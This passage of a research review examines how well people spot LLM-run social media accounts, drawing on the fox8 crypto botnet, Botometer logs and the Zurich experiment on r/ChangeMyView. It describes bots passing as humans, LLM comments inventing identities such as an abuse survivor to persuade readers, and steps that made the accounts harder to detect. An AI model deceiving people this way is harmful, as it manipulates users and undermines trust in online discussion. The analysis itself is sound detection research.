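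The effect of paying participants is harder to judge. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft paper by Zurich researchers, argues that crowdworkers may behave differently from ordinary users because they are paid and know they are being observed. This is plausible for bot detection, since a person with a questionnaire to fill in will probably read more closely than someone reading to pass the time. But someone in a heated argument has a stronger motive to examine an opponent than a survey participant does.

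There is some evidence that newer models are harder to spot. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without a persona, while the older GPT-4o won 21%. Those games were five-minute chats, so they don't show how much more convincing later models would be in a public thread. Readers today have also seen far more AI writing than the Notre Dame students had and may recognise its patterns sooner, but none of these experiments compared earlier and later readers.

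Nobody can convert the Notre Dame scores into a detection rate for X or Reddit, because some of the effects would raise the rate, others would lower it, and most haven't been measured. The exception is prevalence, whose effect on accusations can be calculated.

### Accusing strangers when bots are rare

According to the reconstructed Notre Dame counts, the students flagged 23% of the bots and 9% of the humans. The table illustrates what would happen among 1,000 accounts if users of a real platform flagged bots and humans at the same rates.

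| Share of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (as at Notre Dame) | 163 | 26 | 86% |
| 28% | 64 | 65 | 50% |
| 5% | 12 | 86 | 12% |
| 1% | 2 | 89 | 3% |

When 5% of accounts are bots, users wrongly accuse about seven people for every bot they catch. They are as good at telling bots from humans as before, but there are many more humans to mistake for bots. An accusation is more likely to be right than wrong only when bots make up more than about 28% of accounts. It hardly matters here whether the Notre Dame forms listed every account, because the alternative rates (45% of bots caught and 18% of humans wrongly accused) also make about 12% of accusations correct.

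Overall accuracy, by contrast, would rise. If 5% of accounts were bots, the same users would be right about 88% of the time, and a press release could have reported that people were wrong 12% of the time instead of 58%. A user who called every account human would be right 95% of the time.

In this example, a suspicion still raises the chance that an account is a bot from 5% to 12%. That may justify reading the account's older posts or asking it a question, but it is a poor reason to publicly accuse the account of being a bot, because most suspected accounts belong to people.

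Being more cautious about accusing accounts helps only a little. In the standard signal detection model, someone with the students' sensitivity who accused 1% of humans would catch about 4% of bots. If 5% of accounts were bots, 18% of her accusations would be right.

Agreement between people helps more. If four people with the Notre Dame rates judged the same account and all four flagged it, the chance that it was a bot would rise from 5% to about 69%. But this assumes that they judge independently, which isn't true of people who have read the same stilted comment or each other's accusations.

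The relevant share of bots is the share among accounts similar to the one being judged. It may be far above 5% among accounts that post replies advertising a cryptocurrency, and close to zero in a small group whose members have known each other for years.

Accusations are not always meant to identify bots, either. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that public bot accusations on Twitter increasingly served to discredit and dehumanise people in political discussions. An accuser who mainly wants to insult an opponent may have no evidence, in which case even the 12% would be too high.

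### A botnet found through ChatGPT's refusals

Yang and Menczer found a botnet (a group of bot accounts under common control) by searching Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase from ChatGPT's stock refusals. The search covered October 2022 to April 2023 and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

Even this apparent confession was weak evidence on its own that an account was a bot. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the accounts by hand and concluded that 76 probably belonged to humans who were posting or retweeting something ChatGPT had written, while the other 24 were probably bots.

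During this check, the researchers noticed that some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. They found 1,140 such accounts and named the group "fox8" after one of the sites. The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency, and they replied to and retweeted one another to make their posts look popular. They also contacted users outside the network.

The search could find only accounts that had posted the phrase. Yang and Menczer count 7,972 accounts that posted it but did not belong to fox8. The remaining 1,140 make up the whole botnet, so any account under the same operator that never posted the phrase is missing from the data. The search also missed operators who filtered out refusals, which takes only a simple keyword check, and those who used a model without ChatGPT's restrictions.

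The same selection affects the content of the tweets. Of the 1,205 tweets in which fox8 accounts revealed that they used a language model, 81% came from requests for harmful, hateful or negative content. Yang and Menczer point out that such requests are more likely to produce a refusal, so the figure does not show that the operator mostly wanted harmful posts. A bot that writes friendly comments about football would rarely trigger a refusal, so the search would probably have missed it.

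Botnets exposed in this way can make LLM bots seem easier to spot than they are, since the public hears mostly about those with careless operators. Yang and Menczer think there are probably many more undetected botnets like fox8, which is reasonable. Their data cannot show how many Twitter users had recognised the fox8 accounts before the refusals appeared.

Their attempt to find more bots ran into the prevalence problem. They used OpenAI's AI text classifier, a program that estimated how likely a text was to come from an LLM, and averaged the scores of each account's tweets. They then found the threshold that best separated the fox8 accounts from an equal number of human accounts. At that threshold, the F1 score on this balanced sample was 0.84.

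Yang and Menczer applied the same threshold, which had worked when half of the accounts were bots, to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of Twitter activity. It marked 815 (41%) as bots. They believed that LLM bots were still rare on Twitter, so they inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen". The threshold was nearly useless on this sample, where few of the accounts were bots.

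The older detection program Botometer failed in the opposite way, rating almost all of the fox8 accounts as more like humans than bots. It used more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and contacts, but its developers had trained the current version before ChatGPT's release.

### Whom Twitter users checked with Botometer

Botometer was also a public website where anyone could enter a Twitter account's name and get a score. Elmas used the server's logs from September 2020 to June 2023 to study which accounts people found suspicious. Unlike a survey, the logs record what people did when no researcher had asked them to look for bots.

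Most of the 251 million queries came from programs that checked long lists of accounts. Elmas removed every requester who had ever sent more than 500 queries in a day or had sent them faster than a person could read the results. He counted repeated checks of an account by the same requester on the same day as one. This left about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts, which he compared with a large sample of accounts that were tweeting in the same period.

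| | Checked accounts | Comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| 30 days old or younger | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Median followers | 591 | 154 |
| Median tweets ever posted | 6,461 | 3,993 |
| Automatically generated username | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Tweets mostly in English | 61.8% | 33.7% |

Botometer's users mostly checked established accounts with a fair number of followers, rather than the popular image of a bot as a new account with a long string of digits in its name. They favoured accounts that posted about politics, cryptocurrency, finance or promotions.

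Botometer users ran few checks on fans of Korean pop groups, although many of these fans post in large volumes and repeat themselves. Elmas suggests that people may suspect accounts more for what they advocate than for how automated they look. But he notes that Botometer's users, who mostly speak English, may rarely have come across these fans.

People tended to check accounts that had just been active. In a 1% sample of Twitter, Elmas found tweets from an account on 23.9% of the days when someone first checked it, compared with 16.5% of other days. The true difference is probably larger, because the sample misses most tweets.

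Users checked 85% of the accounts only once. Elmas also found 1,859 spikes, which are days on which at least five requesters checked the same account. Spikes averaged 21 a month until September 2021 and 75 a month afterwards. The largest was on 5 August 2022, when 217 requesters checked Elon Musk's account while he was in a legal dispute with Twitter over the number of bots on the platform. In January 2023, the busiest month of the period, users checked 212 accounts in a four-day cluster, mostly obscure ones with automatically generated names.

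The checked accounts had a median score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like), and only 16.5% scored 0.8 or higher. Accounts that had a spike had a median of 0.63, and 28.3% of them scored 0.8 or higher. By August 2026 the platform had suspended 22.3% of the spike accounts, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. Elmas concludes that suspicion is more reliable when many people share it, and cites a similar result from a study of Reddit users who label AI-made content together. This is consistent with the arithmetic for four accusers, although spikes also followed news stories that sent many people to the same account.

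Neither the scores nor the suspensions can show how often users were right. Botometer missed nearly all of the fox8 accounts, so a low score is weak evidence that a person wrote the posts. Platforms also suspend human accounts for harassment, spam and other offences.

The logs do not record why users checked accounts, and some checks may not have involved suspicion. Botometer let users say whether they thought an account was a bot, a human or a mixture, and 62% of the 5,710 responses were "human". Most users who explained that answer vouched for the account, often because it was their own. Elmas argues that most checks concerned other people's accounts, since returning users made 58% of all checks. That is likely, but returning users could also have been checking whether their own scores had changed.

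The Botometer logs omit bots that nobody suspected and suspicious users who had never heard of the tool, so they cannot be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. They also end about seven months after ChatGPT's release, so most of the checks concerned older kinds of bot.

### Undisclosed LLM accounts on r/ChangeMyView

The University of Zurich experiment comes closer to a detection test on a real platform, because the researchers knew which accounts were theirs. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the accounts were active from November 2024 to March 2025 and commented on 1,061 posts. The draft describes the experiment as still running. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later counted 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in the archive that Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release. (Their introduction gives 34 accounts.)

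Users of r/ChangeMyView award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers wanted to know how often LLM comments would earn one. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For the first, the LLM received only the text of the post. For the second, it also received the poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate LLM had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote these two kinds of reply. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

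Several steps in the procedure probably also made the accounts harder to recognise:

1. The software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, so nobody could catch the models out on recent news.
2. It generated 16 replies to each post, and an LLM chose the best one in a knockout tournament.
3. A researcher read the winning reply to make sure that it was harmless.
4. The account waited between 10 and 180 minutes before posting, usually about 15.

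The Notre Dame bots had no such selection or human review. A malicious operator could easily copy most of these steps, though reading every comment would limit the size of an operation.

The LLM comments earned deltas 17% of the time when they used only the post, 18% with personal information and 9% with the specially trained model, compared with 3% for human comments. These figures cover 478 posts and exclude posts that were later deleted. A delta shows that a comment persuaded a reader, but not what the reader believed about its author. Still, the forum bans AI comments, so a reader who recognised one would have had some reason to report it instead of rewarding it.

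### Whether users, moderators or Reddit noticed

The researchers' claim that no user raised concerns about AI is hard to check. They do not explain how they searched for such concerns, or whether they searched the threads that were later deleted, which were more than half of the total.

The moderators appear to have learned of the experiment from the researchers. Jaidka and Ahmed report that the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended, and that the moderators told the forum on 26 April. In the passages of their statement quoted by Retraction Watch, the moderators call the experiment unauthorised and list some of the characters the accounts had played, but do not claim to have caught the accounts themselves.

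Reddit did not know about the experiment until after it had taken place, according to 404 Media, but Deccan Herald quoted its chief legal officer as saying that the company had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts". These statements can both be true, since Reddit could have found individual accounts suspicious without knowing that a university was running them. It is unclear from the quote when Reddit detected the accounts or whether user reports contributed. The researchers could not have seen every sign of suspicion, because reports to moderators or to the company do not appear in the thread.

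The lack of complaints also depends on both how many readers suspected a bot and how many of those said so in public, so it can't establish either rate by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people read each of the 1,061 comments attentively, making 10,610 readings. If none of these led to a complaint, the true complaint rate was probably below 0.03%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That is compatible with 23% of readers suspecting a bot, as at Notre Dame, if fewer than one in 800 of them spoke up, but also with only 0.3% suspecting one if one in ten of them did.

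Suspicious readers had reasons to keep quiet. An accusation takes effort and may start a quarrel, and r/ChangeMyView has extensive rules to keep discussions civil. The lack of accusations against the Zurich accounts would mean little if users almost never publicly accused human commenters of using AI in the same months, but it would be better evidence that readers took them for human if such accusations were common. The bot-free group at Rochester provided this kind of comparison, but the Zurich draft contains nothing like it.

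According to Jaidka and Ahmed, some members of the forum asked after the disclosure whether the researchers could be sure that humans had been answering their accounts at all. Some of the readers may have been other people's bots, which can happen in any experiment on an open platform.

### How the comments differed from human ones

Jaidka and Ahmed used Llama 3.3 70B to classify the arguments in all 1,532 comments. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a member of a profession or ethnic group, or a survivor of abuse. About 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% to an outside source, such as a law or a study. In earlier research on the same forum, most human counter-arguments appealed to neither.

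The invented experiences may have helped the Zurich accounts avoid detection. Readers in the Collective Turing Test complained that AI conversations lacked personal stories, and anyone who relied on that clue would have taken many of the Zurich comments for human.

The human figures used for comparison come from other studies, not the same threads, so differences in subject could explain part of the gap. Jaidka and Ahmed found disagreement in 93% of the LLM comments, far more than in the human comments. But r/ChangeMyView requires every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it, as the Zurich researchers explain in their draft. If the human sample included replies further down the threads, where agreement is allowed, this rule would account for some of that difference.

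Even a reliable difference would have been hard to notice from a single comment, and few readers can have seen more than one. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never returned to a discussion they had joined. Each account posted about 46 comments on average, but a reader would have had to open an account's history to notice that it kept citing studies and claiming relevant experience, and that most of its comments were 200 to 256 words long. A poster who asked one of the accounts a follow-up question would usually have received no answer, much like the students at Notre Dame.

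### Ethical objections and a possible alternative

Critics objected to the characters the accounts played as well as to the lack of consent. According to the moderators' statement, these characters included a rape victim, a counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that its importance to society justified breaking the forum's rules. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, argued that the researchers had harmed the forum itself, because members may no longer trust that they are talking to people. The university described the risks as minimal in a response quoted by the moderators.

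The objectors did not oppose all research on the forum. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderation team gladly helps researchers who contact it beforehand, and pointed to earlier studies the forum had taken part in.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe another approach, using open platforms such as Bluesky, where independent researchers can alter the app or the feed that real users see. Volunteers could use an app with a private button for marking accounts they suspected, which would record suspicions that people don't post publicly. The researchers would still need some accounts that they knew to be human or bot, and permission to run any bots among them. Telling volunteers what the button was for would also bring back the problem of forewarning, though they might stop thinking about it over several months.
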